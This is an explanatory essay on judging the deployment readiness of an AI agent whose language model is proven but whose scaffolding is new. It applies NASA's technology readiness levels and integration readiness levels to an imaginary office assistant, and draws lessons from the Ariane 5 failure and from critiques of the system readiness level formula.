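# Judging whether an AI agent is ready to deploy when its model is proven and its scaffolding is new

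## What is an agent made of, and what does it mean to call a part mature?

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task in several steps and lets a language model choose each step. The model is the trained part of the agent. It takes in text or images and produces output, usually text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that does what the model cannot do by itself, such as opening a mailbox or moving a calendar entry. Engineers call this software scaffolding, though many papers call it a harness.

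The model and the scaffolding often differ greatly in age. A company can take a model that millions of people already use and, within a few weeks, wrap it in software that nobody outside the company has run. Someone must then decide whether to trust the combination with real work. Spacecraft and weapons engineers face a similar problem when they put a proven component into a new vehicle, and they have long graded technologies on numerical scales before committing to them.

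An imaginary company plans to give its staff an office assistant that reads email, manages a calendar and remembers preferences, such as one employee's dislike of meetings before ten. The assistant's model has a long record in wide public use. The company's engineers wrote the memory store, which holds the preferences, and the orchestration, which determines what runs next. They have tried each of these only in isolation.

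### One full cycle

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to move Thursday's meeting with Dana to the following week. The scaffolding first assembles a prompt, which is the model's input text. The prompt contains the developers' standing instructions, the employee's request, a record of any earlier steps, and whatever the memory store returns about the employee. It also lists the tools, which are the operations the model can request: searching the calendar, reading a message, and sending an invitation.

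The model reads the prompt and produces text, but nothing has happened in the calendar yet. The orchestration first has to work out what the text is. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the possibilities: a final answer, a request to use a tool, or a malformed string that is neither. Here the text is a request to search Thursday's calendar for Dana's name.

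Before running the search, the scaffolding checks the agent's permissions, which are the rules on what it may read or change and which actions need a person's consent. Searching is harmless, so the scaffolding allows it. Sending a new invitation to Dana might require the employee's approval first. These rules can matter more than anything else in the design, because the same model with the same tools can do far more damage if it is allowed to send mail unsupervised.

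The search returns two meetings, both with Dana, and the scaffolding adds this result to the record of the task. If the record is too long for the model, the scaffolding cuts or summarises the older parts. It may also write something to the memory store for later use. The orchestration then calls the model again, retries a failed step, hands part of the job to another agent, or stops. In this case it builds a new prompt that includes the two meetings, and the model should ask the employee which one to move.

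Zhang and colleagues put the cycle into the notation of control theory. Let $s_t$ stand for everything the agent holds at step $t$: the text currently in front of the model and any lasting memory. The scaffolding selects and arranges part of this, written $c(s_t)$, and the model draws its output $a_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on that selection alone:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$$

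Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ is its trained weights. The action produces a result $o_t$, such as the list of meetings, and the scaffolding combines $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ into the next state, $s_{t+1}$.

The model sees only $c(s_t)$, never the full state, and it carries nothing from one step to the next except what the scaffolding puts back in front of it. If a summary drops the fact that Dana is away on Tuesday, the model may well propose Tuesday, however good it is. Zhang and colleagues treat error recovery and coherence over long tasks as properties of the scaffolding and not of the model. That seems too strong, because a model that reads an error message can still respond to it well or badly, and they accept that fewer things go wrong in the first place with a more capable model. But it is hard to dispute that nearly everything the model reads after the first step has passed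 through software that may be a few weeks old, and this is enough to make it risky to judge an agent by its model.

A test of the assistant therefore covers only one configuration, meaning one exact combination of model version, scaffolding version, settings and permissions.

### Maturity and deployment readiness

Maturity is how far someone has shown a thing to work, by what evidence and under what conditions. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion* defines rating a technology in almost the same terms, as determining "what was demonstrated and under what conditions it was demonstrated". The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) stresses that an assessment covers a technology at a specific point in time and does not remove the risk. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) states that its levels do not measure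 design validity, so a high rating does not show that a design is good.

An agent is ready to deploy when the evidence is good enough for one stated use, given its stakes and safeguards. A track record alone cannot establish readiness, because readiness also depends on what happens if the agent fails. The standard term "technology readiness level" is misleading here because it refers to a measure of maturity.

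In NASA's early practice, the level a component had to reach before it could fly depended on what kind of component it was. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017), a history of the scale, treats a 1989 paper by three NASA officials as the key document. Under that paper's thresholds, electronic circuits could fly at level 5, after successful ground tests in a simulated environment, while propulsion systems needed at least level 6 and preferably 7. At level 5, then, a circuit could fly and an engine could not, presumably because you can learn more about a circuit than about an engine from a ground test. Héder complains that later users of the scale lost this refinement. For example, when congressional auditors recommended the scale for weapons programmes in 1999, they proposed a minimum of level 7 for every technology. A single minimum is easier to enforce, but it doesn't account for what each part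 is for.

A similar case in software is genetic programming, in which a program selects and modifies some of its own content in search of a better fit. Armstrong (2010) says in *Applying Technical Readiness Levels to Software* that it might be acceptable for finding the best predictor of hurricane paths but is probably not mature enough for a safety-critical program, even though the technique and its record are the same in both cases.

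The maturity of the office assistant's parts doesn't determine whether they are ready for a particular use. Its memory store is immature, yet it may be good enough if the assistant only suggests meeting times and the employee reads every suggestion before acting on it. A forgotten preference would then waste a few seconds. The model is mature, yet even after years of answering the public's questions, it may be unready for an assistant that approves invoices with nobody checking. *Determining the lines of system maturity, system readiness and capability readiness*, a systems engineering paper, starts from the observation that systems people believed were ready often behave unacceptably once they enter the real world, frequently because people overlooked some aspect of the real setting.

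### The scales

The technology readiness level, or TRL, rates a single technology from 1 to 9. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the agency's researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA did not formally define until 1989. By then NASA wanted to develop some technologies before any particular mission needed them, so managers needed a way to grade technologies that had no mission to test them in flight. John Mankins, also at NASA, added levels 8 and 9 and set out the full scale in a 1995 white paper. The Department of Defense endorsed it in 2001.

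The middle column below paraphrases the definitions in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*. The right column applies the agency's wording for software to the assistant's memory store.

| TRL | What someone has shown | The memory store at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Research explains how a program could store and look up facts about a person |
| 2 | A practical application, still speculative | A design for storing office preferences, with trials on invented data |
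| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | The store saves and returns preferences when engineers run it alone |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | The store runs with the model and the orchestration on a developer's machine |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | The store runs inside the assistant against a realistic simulated mailbox and calendar |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A prototype copes with a full-sized office's mail, partly connected to existing systems |
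| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | A prototype with all key functions works on live accounts |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The final version, fully connected and documented, passes every test |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds in real operation | The final version has a documented record of daily use by staff |

On this scale the assistant's model is at level 9, and its memory store and orchestration are at level 3 each.

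Whether a technology reaches levels 5 and 6 depends heavily on what counts as a "relevant environment". The Department of Defense defines it as a test environment that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real operation, and warns that a few demonstrations under favourable conditions are not enough. For the assistant, a relevant environment would need long threads that contradict each other, clashing invitations, a calendar service that sometimes fails to respond, and mail from strangers asking it to do things its owner would not want. A tidy mailbox with twenty messages would not qualify. The official tables are slightly inconsistent, since NASA's heading for level 6 uses "operational" where the other versions use "relevant", although the hardware description beside it uses "relevant".

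It is also unclear what a level applies to. Armstrong objects that the software versions of the scale, at both NASA and the Department of Defense, mostly track the progress of a specific product rather than that of the underlying technology. Language models as a technology have years of operation behind them, but the version a company plugs into its assistant may be much newer. The older hardware guidance is fairly strict about new versions. In NASA's illustration, the space shuttle's fuel cells stay at level 9 while a proposed major improvement to them starts at level 1. Mankins's table, which appears in the National Research Council's *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* (2008), is a little more lenient. It would have a new engine for an existing reusable launch vehicle start over "at the appropriate level", which is still below 9. A level 9 for the assistant's model should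 therefore mean that this version has the operating record, not just an earlier one with the same brand name.

Forbes (2009), in *System Readiness Level Update*, argues that a list of TRLs gives no insight into the connections between technologies, which is where most complex systems fail. The integration readiness level, or IRL, is meant to fill that gap by rating one connection at a time. Sauser, Forbes and colleagues (2009), in *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition*, describe nine levels. At level 1 engineers have identified an interface between two components, at level 3 the components can exchange data that each can interpret, and at level 9 the connection has worked in real operation. Level 4 requires that the data received is the data sent, with some mechanism for checking it. Sauser and colleagues write that many failed integrations never got past level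 3 because people assumed that components able to exchange data were fully integrated. The assistant's engineers could easily make the same assumption, because the connection appears to work whenever the memory store returns a sentence and the model reads it. If the store returns another employee's preference, nothing in the scaffolding detects the error.

The system readiness level (SRL) is meant to describe the whole system. *From TRL to SRL* (Sauser, Verma and colleagues, 2006) proposed it as an index that engineers calculate from the TRLs of the parts and the IRLs of the connections. The index has clear appeal for a manager with dozens of components to track, but whether such ratings can sensibly go into a formula is a separate question.

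NASA's method is blunter and needs no formula. A system takes the level of its lowest-rated element, or a lower level if the elements have never run together as a unit. By that rule the assistant is at level 3 at best, and the model's 9 does not affect the result. This is a reasonable grade, but it discards information that someone deciding about the assistant would want. The model's years of public use may show that it understands ordinary requests to move a meeting. It is much less clear that they show how it behaves when the memory store supplies a false preference or a stranger's email contains instructions, because in most of that use the model had no memory store and no access to anyone's mail.

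The Department of Defense describes software at level 9 as "readily repeatable and reusable", which suggests that a proven model's record might still count when the model is reused. But NASA holds that a proven system is no longer at level 9 once its architecture or environment has changed, and the office assistant changes both. This leaves open what we can infer about the assistant from its model's record.

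## What does a component's good record prove once it is reused in a new system?

A heritage component is a part proven in one system and then built into another. According to GAO, the second use may differ in the part's form, fit or function, its environment, or how its manufacturer makes it. Such parts are attractive because someone else has already paid for most of the testing. The office assistant's model is a heritage component, and the company probably chose it in large part for its years of public use.

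Under NASA's rule, a component rated 9 drops to level 5, "at least initially", if the architecture and the environment have changed. Engineers then compare the new use with the old one and run further tests where needed. If the new environment or the new architecture turns out to be close enough to the old, they can raise the rating to 6 or 7. They can restore the 9 only after the component has worked in the new system.

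NASA's flowchart for assessors is a little stricter than its text. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015), a study of how organisations use the scale, reproduces the top of the chart. A unit reaches level 9 only if an identical unit has operated in an identical configuration and environment. If only the configuration differs, the unit drops to level 5.

Level 5 is a sensible starting point. The rule treats years of operation elsewhere as roughly equal to one good test under conditions that resemble the new ones. Its weak point is the phrase "sufficiently close", because NASA gives no measure of closeness and relies on the judgement of experienced engineers. NASA staff also told Olechowski and colleagues that they were still considering how replacing a single part of a level 9 vehicle with a less mature one affects the vehicle's level. The written guidance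 implies that the whole vehicle drops, but evidently not everyone at NASA accepts this.

A heritage component can also go unrated. Many organisations assess only their "critical technologies", and a team in a hurry will tend to list only the parts it has just built. GAO's definition also includes necessary technologies that are "used in a new or novel way", which would put the assistant's model on the list along with the memory store.

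### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket lost its guidance about 30 seconds after takeoff and broke up. The official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to software that had never failed in this way on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the results to the main computer, which steers the nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one on standby, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One function aligned the unit's instruments before launch. Its results are meaningless once the rocket is moving, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, instead of spending 45 minutes or more on a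 fresh alignment. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the developers kept it anyway. The board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

The alignment function produced a value related to horizontal velocity, which the software converted from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This made sense for a random hardware fault, when a healthy backup would take over, but the backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as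 flight data. The computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart. By the board's timings, the alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

The developers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80%, reasoning that those three either were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This reasoning was correct for the horizontal value on Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data.

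Testing could still have caught the problem. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to demand, but never with the new rocket's trajectory. Engineers also ran many simulations of the complete flight with real equipment, except for the two inertial units, which they simulated in software. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered them already fully qualified. They also argued, among other things, that the test signals could not match the units' precision and that real equipment cannot simulate its own failures. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still saw "a definite risk" in assuming that qualification in isolation, or previous use on Ariane 4, had validated the units. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory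 and reproduced the failure.

Ariane 4's record was accurate but limited. The software always contained the unprotected conversion, but the older rocket's trajectory never pushed the value past the limit. A run of successes shows that a component works under the conditions it has encountered, but gives little idea of how close those conditions came to making it fail.

The heritage rule might have saved the rocket, because it would have lowered the units' rating and so removed one of the reasons for leaving them out of the simulations. But it would not have shown that horizontal velocity was the difference that mattered. Even level 5 looks generous, because a relevant environment for this unit had to include the trajectory, and no test did.

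The board recommended complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible, and trajectory data in the specifications. It wanted reviewers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about its input values, and to see all restrictions on a unit's use in writing. It also preferred to assume that software is faulty until shown to be correct, rather than the reverse. One accident can't show how often reuse goes wrong, since many reused parts work without prompting an inquiry.

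### Do ratings predict how projects turn out?

A low rating is worth acting on only if it is related to later outcomes. GAO's best-known evidence is a comparison of four products, which it first published in 1999.

| Product | TRLs of the listed technologies at the start | Cost growth | Schedule delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
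| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

GAO also describes two larger programmes. Future Combat Systems was the US Army's plan for 14 weapon systems joined by an information network. In March 2008, after five years and $12 billion, it was halfway through its development schedule and budget, but 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. It was cancelled in 2011. A polar weather satellite programme run by the Departments of Defense and Commerce committed to building satellites when only 1 of its 14 critical technologies was mature, and then had cost increases and delays. After the contractor did more verification testing, one of those technologies turned out to be less mature than assessors had thought, which shows that a rating can fall even when the technology hasn't changed.

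These cases fit the claim that immature technology causes trouble, but they are weak evidence for it, because there are only a few and the auditors chose them after the results were known. GAO also attributes the Comanche's overruns partly to changes in its scope, funding and pace, and the end of Future Combat Systems partly to cost, acquisition strategy and poor oversight. In the table, both troubled products are weapons and both successful ones are commercial, so the difference could be that commercial projects run more smoothly. A helicopter that needs five immature technologies is also a harder project than a satellite with one new solar array, and it might well have run late even if its engineers had matured everything first.

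Larger samples help somewhat. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 Department of Defense programmes. Those whose technologies were at readiness level 7 or higher when system development began finished practically on time and on budget. The rest averaged 32% growth in development cost and a 20-month delay. A study of 37 weapon systems found that guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns. But other researchers found no significant correlation between carrying out a formal readiness assessment and system quality or programme performance.

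These findings are compatible. Starting with mature technology may help a project even if holding an assessment does not, since managers can ignore the result. I'd treat a low rating at the start as a warning about cost and schedule, though none of these studies assigned programmes at random. But nearly all of this evidence concerns budgets and deadlines. The office assistant's owners need to know whether a highly rated system will behave well once people depend on it, and the studies are much less help with that.

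### How ratings go wrong in use

Even a scale that predicts well depends on how well people apply it. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 people with experience of TRLs at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. They also read internal guidelines and industry standards, and grouped the problems they found into 15 challenges. The interviewees worked in hardware development (those from Google worked on consumer electronics), so the findings apply to software only by analogy.

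Optimism is the most obvious problem. An engineering manager at John Deere said that "the person who favors the technology" inevitably gives it a higher level than everybody else does. This is hard to avoid because that person is often also the one who understands the technology best. GAO describes optimism as pervasive in acquisition programmes, partly because managers may need the promised performance to obtain funding and contractors may exaggerate maturity before a contract is awarded.

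Vague definitions make the optimism harder to challenge. NASA concedes that an environment relevant to one application may be irrelevant to another, and GAO reports that organisations and disciplines often mean different things by "relevant environment". A risk manager at Bombardier described reviews in which one person asks for a specific test and another insists that a simulation is enough. The makers of the office assistant could therefore test their memory store on a tidy mailbox and sincerely report level 5.

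Integration gets too little attention because assessors usually rate components one by one. A BP technology manager with 18 years in the oil industry blamed many of the big mistakes he had seen on poorly managed interfaces. A consultant in the same industry said it was not unusual for two pieces of equipment to mismatch, or to need several iterations before they worked together. A systems engineer at Alstom did not consider a technology ready unless it integrated with what was around it, but the company had not found a way to write this into its procedures.

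*A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016) surveyed practitioners, mainly through the International Council on Systems Engineering, to find out which of the 15 challenges mattered most. Of the 167 usable responses, 113 were complete enough for the ranking. Each of these respondents saw 15 sets of five challenges and chose the most and least critical in each set. A challenge's score was the number of times it was chosen as most critical minus the number of times it was chosen as least critical. Each respondent saw each challenge five times, so one person's score for it could range from −5 to 5.

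Integration ranked first with an average of 1.83, followed by the maturity of interfaces (1.47), changes of component or environment (1.30) and the lack of a measure for the whole system (0.88). The imprecision of the scale averaged 0.35 and the subjectivity of assessors 0.15. Visual presentation of the ratings ranked last, at −2.67. In *Technology readiness levels*, Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) combined the interviews with the survey and again ranked the system-level problems highest, although researchers had already published a good deal about them.

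I wouldn't rely on the exact order. The survey invitation went to about 5,370 members of the council, and very few answered. Systems engineers work on integration for a living, so it's no surprise that they rank it first. People who produce ratings may also be slow to notice their own optimism, which could explain why subjectivity ranked in the middle. But the top four problems describe the office assistant reasonably well, since it joins a proven part to two new ones in a setting where none of them has worked before.

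### The same model with tools

A company can give a chat model tools without changing the model's trained weights. The model then keeps what it learned about language and ordinary office life, along with its flaws. If it reliably understood "move Thursday's meeting to next week" in a chat window, it will probably understand the same sentence in an assistant that can use tools. This part of its record carries over and is useful evidence about the new system.

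Nearly everything around the weights is different in the assistant. The model answers one person's typed words in a simple chat, but much of what it reads in the assistant depends on its own earlier choices, and its output goes to a program that may act on it. The model therefore starts at level 5 in the assistant under NASA's rule. Analysis might raise it to 6 or 7 if the same version had already worked in other agents with similar tools and mail. A record of chat alone doesn't seem similar enough to justify raising it.

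Someone who asks a chat model a question sees the answer before acting on it. If the model gives the wrong date, the person notices or asks again, and the mistake doesn't affect the model's reputation. For years, human readers may have kept the model's mistakes from causing harm, much as Ariane 4's trajectory kept a dangerous value within bounds. That protection is gone when the model is reused in an assistant that changes the calendar without approval.

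A language model's limits are harder to identify than the rocket's. Investigators could find the faulty conversion in the rocket's code, state its limit as a number, and compare that number with the trajectory. Nobody can read a comparable list of limits from a model's weights, so the comparison of old and new conditions that NASA asks for will have to rely more on tests and less on analysis.

The tests should include the model by itself, because a rating of 9 does not imply any particular failure rate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently 18 models handle elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Its 544 prompts are grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%)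 when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and related prompts.

The same five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could do the tasks but sometimes failed. A person in a chat can ask again, but an agent may act on the first answer. Suppose a job takes 20 model calls, each with a 97% chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the job succeeds with probability $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$. This is only an illustration, because real agents can notice and repair some errors, and real errors are not independent.

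Error rates on routine office requests are probably lower than on this exam, because Kelly and colleagues built it from tasks that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and they favoured failures that would look absurd to a person. They also limited the exam to single exchanges so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it. The exam is therefore a good check on the supposedly mature part, but it doesn't measure how that part behaves in any given agent.

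Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The same weakness also appeared when *TuringSpace* (2026) had models solve interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. The models operated the screen accurately, but perception errors caused 57.1% of their failures. Seeing the result of an action often didn't help. In one example, a model straightened a crooked photo, checked the result, and submitted it as level when it was still three degrees off. Even GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts.

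Scaffolding that has the model check its own work as a safeguard may not catch the model's errors. If the model misreads the screen the first time, it may misread it again during the check, much as Ariane 5's backup unit failed because it ran the same software as the active one. A different company's model may also miss the same errors. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of visual perception, eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in all three runs. These shared failures made up 61.8% of the counting items. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later, did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception, so a newer model is not necessarily better at everything.

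How much of this matters depends on the assistant's inputs. If it handles only text, its owners can worry less about coffee mugs and crooked photos. If it reads screenshots or scanned invitations, they need to test for these errors. In either case, they can borrow the exam's method by phrasing a typical request in four ways, running each version four times, and passing the request only if all 16 runs are right. In an office that makes 500 such requests a week, getting 15 out of 16 right would mean about 30 mistakes a week, though the same rate would seem excellent to someone chatting with the model.

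## Can the maturity of a system be calculated from the maturity of its parts?

Managers who have a rating for every part of a system usually want one figure for the whole. The best-known attempt to calculate one from TRLs and IRLs is the system readiness level (SRL), which Brian Sauser and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology developed from 2006 onward.

### Rating the connections

*Determining System Interoperability using an Integration Readiness Level* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2006) gave the IRL scale seven levels. Sauser took the idea from the seven-layer scheme that network engineers use to describe how computers communicate, according to *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024), the National Academies' summary of a workshop for the US Army. The researchers later added two levels for testing and use in the complete system. The table's right column applies the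 nine-level version to the link between the office assistant's memory store and its model.

| IRL | What engineers have shown about the connection | The store's link to the model at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They have identified an interface | Stored preferences will reach the model as text in its prompt |
| 2 | The components can influence each other through it | Adding a stored sentence to the prompt changes the model's output |
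| 3 | The components exchange data that each can interpret | The model understands the preferences, and the store can file new ones |
| 4 | The data received is the data sent, and something checks this | The scaffolding verifies that each preference arrives whole and belongs to the right employee |
| 5 | At least one component can start, manage and end the exchange | The model can request a lookup, and the exchange ends cleanly if the store does not answer |
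| 6 | The components specify what they exchange, label its units and translate formats | Each preference carries a date and time zone, and old formats convert correctly |
| 7 | The connection meets its requirements, such as speed and reliability | Lookups are fast and accurate enough for a full-sized office |
| 8 | The connection works in a test of the whole system | The link works inside the complete assistant on realistic mail |
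| 9 | The connection works in real operation | Staff rely on it in daily work |

The 2006 study illustrates the scale with NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost partly because two separately evaluated technologies used different units, one metric and the other English. The study rated the technologies 8 and 9. It rated the link between them at least level 3 but below level 6, and used 5 for simplicity.

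That failure can fairly be described as two mature parts joined by an immature link. But the researchers rated the link after an inquiry had explained the loss, and they had the same advantage with their later cases, which included Ariane 5 and the Hubble Space Telescope. An engineer rating dozens of links before launch might not have given this one a 5.

One number may also be too little to describe a single connection. Popovich (2025), a spacecraft engineer, doubts in *The TRA Tool* that one level can represent an interface that spans several engineering domains. The memory store's link could be at level 6 for date formats but only at level 3 for identifying whose preference is stored. Popovich also reproduces newer definitions of the levels that follow the TRLs more closely. Level 4 now requires validation in a laboratory, and level 5 requires it in a relevant environment. The test conditions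 are clearer, but level 4 no longer explicitly requires a check that data arrives intact. Two assessors who both report level 4 may therefore mean different things if they use different definitions.

### The formula

Sauser's group first tried asking experts to rate systems. A system with two parts and one link has 567 possible combinations of levels, given nine levels for each part and seven for the link. The researchers cut these to 171, selected 26, and asked 30 specialists to rate the maturity of a system with each combination. Only a third responded. A table of such ratings would require no arithmetic on the levels, but it would be impossibly large for a system with 20 parts.

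The group then turned to a formula, which Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009), in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, set out in full. Engineers first divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that the top level becomes 1. A part's connection to itself counts as 1 and a missing connection as 0. Each part then gets its own score:

$$\text{SRL}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} \text{IRL}_{ij}\,\text{TRL}_j$$

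Here $\text{IRL}_{ij}$ is the rating of the link between parts $i$ and $j$, and $n_i$ is the number of connections part $i$ has, including the one to itself. The formula adds up the TRLs of the part and its neighbours, giving less weight to neighbours with poor links, and divides by the number of connections. The system's SRL is the average of these scores. An earlier version of the formula gave missing links a 9, which raised the results.

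Suppose the assistant's engineers connect the model, the memory store and the orchestration to one another and rate all three links at 3. The model's score is then

$$\frac{1 + 0.33 \times 0.33 + 0.33 \times 0.33}{3} \approx 0.41$$

The memory store and the orchestration score 0.26 each, and the average gives the assistant an SRL of 0.31. Sauser and colleagues match ranges of the SRL to the stages of a defence programme. Anything below 0.40 belongs to the earliest stage, when a team is still refining its concept. If the engineers brought all three links to level 9 and changed nothing else, the SRL would rise to 0.56, in the second stage, technology development. The ranges come from trial calculations on sample systems, and the researchers were still checking them in the field.

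The formula can reveal problems that a list of TRLs would not show. The 2009 paper applies it to a 20-part system for US Navy ships, using illustrative ratings. One part has the highest TRL, 9, but scores only 0.58, well below the whole system's 0.76, because both of its links to other parts are at level 5.

### Why the arithmetic fails

*The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (Kujawski, 2010) applies the formula to a three-part example that Sauser's group had used. Part 1 has a TRL of 9, and parts 2 and 3 each have a TRL of 6. The link between parts 1 and 2 is at level 1, the link between parts 2 and 3 is at level 7, and parts 1 and 3 have no link. The parts score 0.54, 0.43 and 0.59, so the SRL is 0.52.

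Kujawski then added a perfect link between parts 1 and 3. Part 3's score changed as follows:

$$\frac{0.67 + 0.78 \times 0.67}{2} \approx 0.59 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{0.67 + 0.78 \times 0.67 + 1 \times 1}{3} \approx 0.73$$

Part 3's own TRL of 6 is only 0.67 on this scale, so its score is now higher than its rating. The score rose without any further work on the part, because the formula now includes part 1's TRL in its average. The same thing happens in the office assistant. With perfect links, the memory store scores 0.56, the same as the model, although its own TRL is only 0.33 on this scale.

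A high rating in one place can therefore make up for a low one elsewhere. Kujawski compares this with the credit scores behind the 2008 financial crisis, citing Michael Lewis's *The Big Short*. A pool of borrowers who all score 615 has the same average as a pool in which half score 550 and half score 680, but the second pool is far more likely to suffer huge losses. A system with one very immature part is similar because users will depend on that part however mature the others are.

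Kujawski's deeper objection is that TRLs and IRLs are ordinal scales, meaning that their numbers give only an order. Level 5 is above level 4, but nobody has defined how far above, and the step from 5 to 6 may be much larger or smaller. Finishing positions in a race work the same way. Second and third place may be a second apart or a minute apart, so adding up the positions of a team's members doesn't give the team's total time.

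If only the order of the levels matters, replacing the numbers with others in the same order should not change any conclusion. The SRL fails this test. The office assistant has parts at levels 9, 3 and 3. Suppose a rival has parts at 5, 5 and 4, and all links in both products are at level 9. Now rename level 4 as 6 and level 5 as 7. Levels 6, 7 and 8 must move up to stay in order, say to 7.5, 8 and 8.5, but this affects neither product because neither has a part at those levels.

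| | Office assistant | Rival | Which is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRL with the usual labels | 0.56 | 0.52 | Office assistant |
| SRL with the new labels | 0.56 | 0.74 | Rival |
| Lowest level with the usual labels | 3 | 4 | Rival |
| Lowest level with the new labels | 3 | 6 | Rival |

The evidence about both products hasn't changed, yet the SRL now favours the other one. Its ranking depends on the assumption that the nine levels are equally spaced, and nobody has measured the spacing. *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (Kujawski, 2013) calls matrix operations on such data "meaningless".

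Sauser and colleagues warn against comparing the SRLs of different systems, so they could object to this comparison. They liken the SRL to a student's grade average, which also turns ordinal data into numbers, and say it is hard to compare a physics student's average with a biology student's. But the two sets of ratings could equally describe one assistant at two times. Suppose the company replaces its level 9 model with a level 5 one, and meanwhile raises the memory store to 5 and the orchestration to 4. The SRL falls from 0.56 to 0.52 with the usual labels but rises to 0.74 with the new ones, so the company can't rely on the formula to determine whether its assistant has become more mature.

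If the set of connections stays the same and no rating falls, the SRL can't go down, whatever the labels. Any change in the SRL is then in the right direction, although its size still means nothing. Many engineering programmes meet these conditions, since their parts mostly gain maturity as work goes on. A company that often replaces its agent's model can't rely on them, because each replacement may lower a rating.

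### The reply and the repairs

Sauser answered Kujawski in a September 2010 email, which Kujawski showed at the conference. Sauser wrote that the group could present equally good counter-arguments, and that the SRL "has been working well with all of our customers and stakeholders". He offered to put Kujawski in touch with them, but Kujawski said he never received the contact details.

Satisfied users are some evidence that a management tool is useful, but they don't show that its formula is valid, because the benefit may come from the work people do before they calculate anything. One lesson listed in *System Readiness Level* (Sauser, 2016) is that rating parts and links leads to insightful discussions across a team. A team could have those discussions without multiplying the ratings.

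In 2016, Sauser cautioned users to treat the SRL as an indicator of current readiness and not as a prediction, to use it alongside other measures, and to compare a system only with itself over time. His advice to avoid looking at individual TRLs and IRLs along the way, if this would make users expect a particular overall result, is harder to defend. Kujawski noticed that a part had scored above its own rating by comparing individual levels with the results. The 2009 paper gave better advice when it told users to examine the whole spread of component scores and not rely on one number.

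The SRL also inherits the weaknesses of its input ratings. *System Maturity and Architecture Assessment Methods, Processes, and Tools* (Sauser, 2012) reports trials with US Army and Navy organisations, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, but also reports that the method still had not made assessments less subjective. *A probabilistic approach to system maturity assessment* (Tan, Ramirez-Marquez and Sauser, 2011) proposes using probabilities to limit the effect of individual opinion. This may be a good way to represent disagreement over whether a rating should be 4 or 5, but it doesn't establish how far apart 4 and 5 are.

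Other researchers tried to fix the mathematics. *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels* (McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2013) derived four properties that an SRL formula should have and found that tropical algebra satisfies them. Tropical algebra replaces addition with taking a minimum or maximum, and multiplication with ordinary addition. Taking a minimum is safe with ordinal data, but adding a TRL to an IRL still depends on the spacing of the levels. *Incidence matrix approach for calculating readiness levels* (London, Holzer and colleagues, 2014) compared four ways of calculating the SRL and looked for inaccurate assessments caused by the mathematics itself, which it called "readiness reversals". The paper's own method produced fewer of them than the others.

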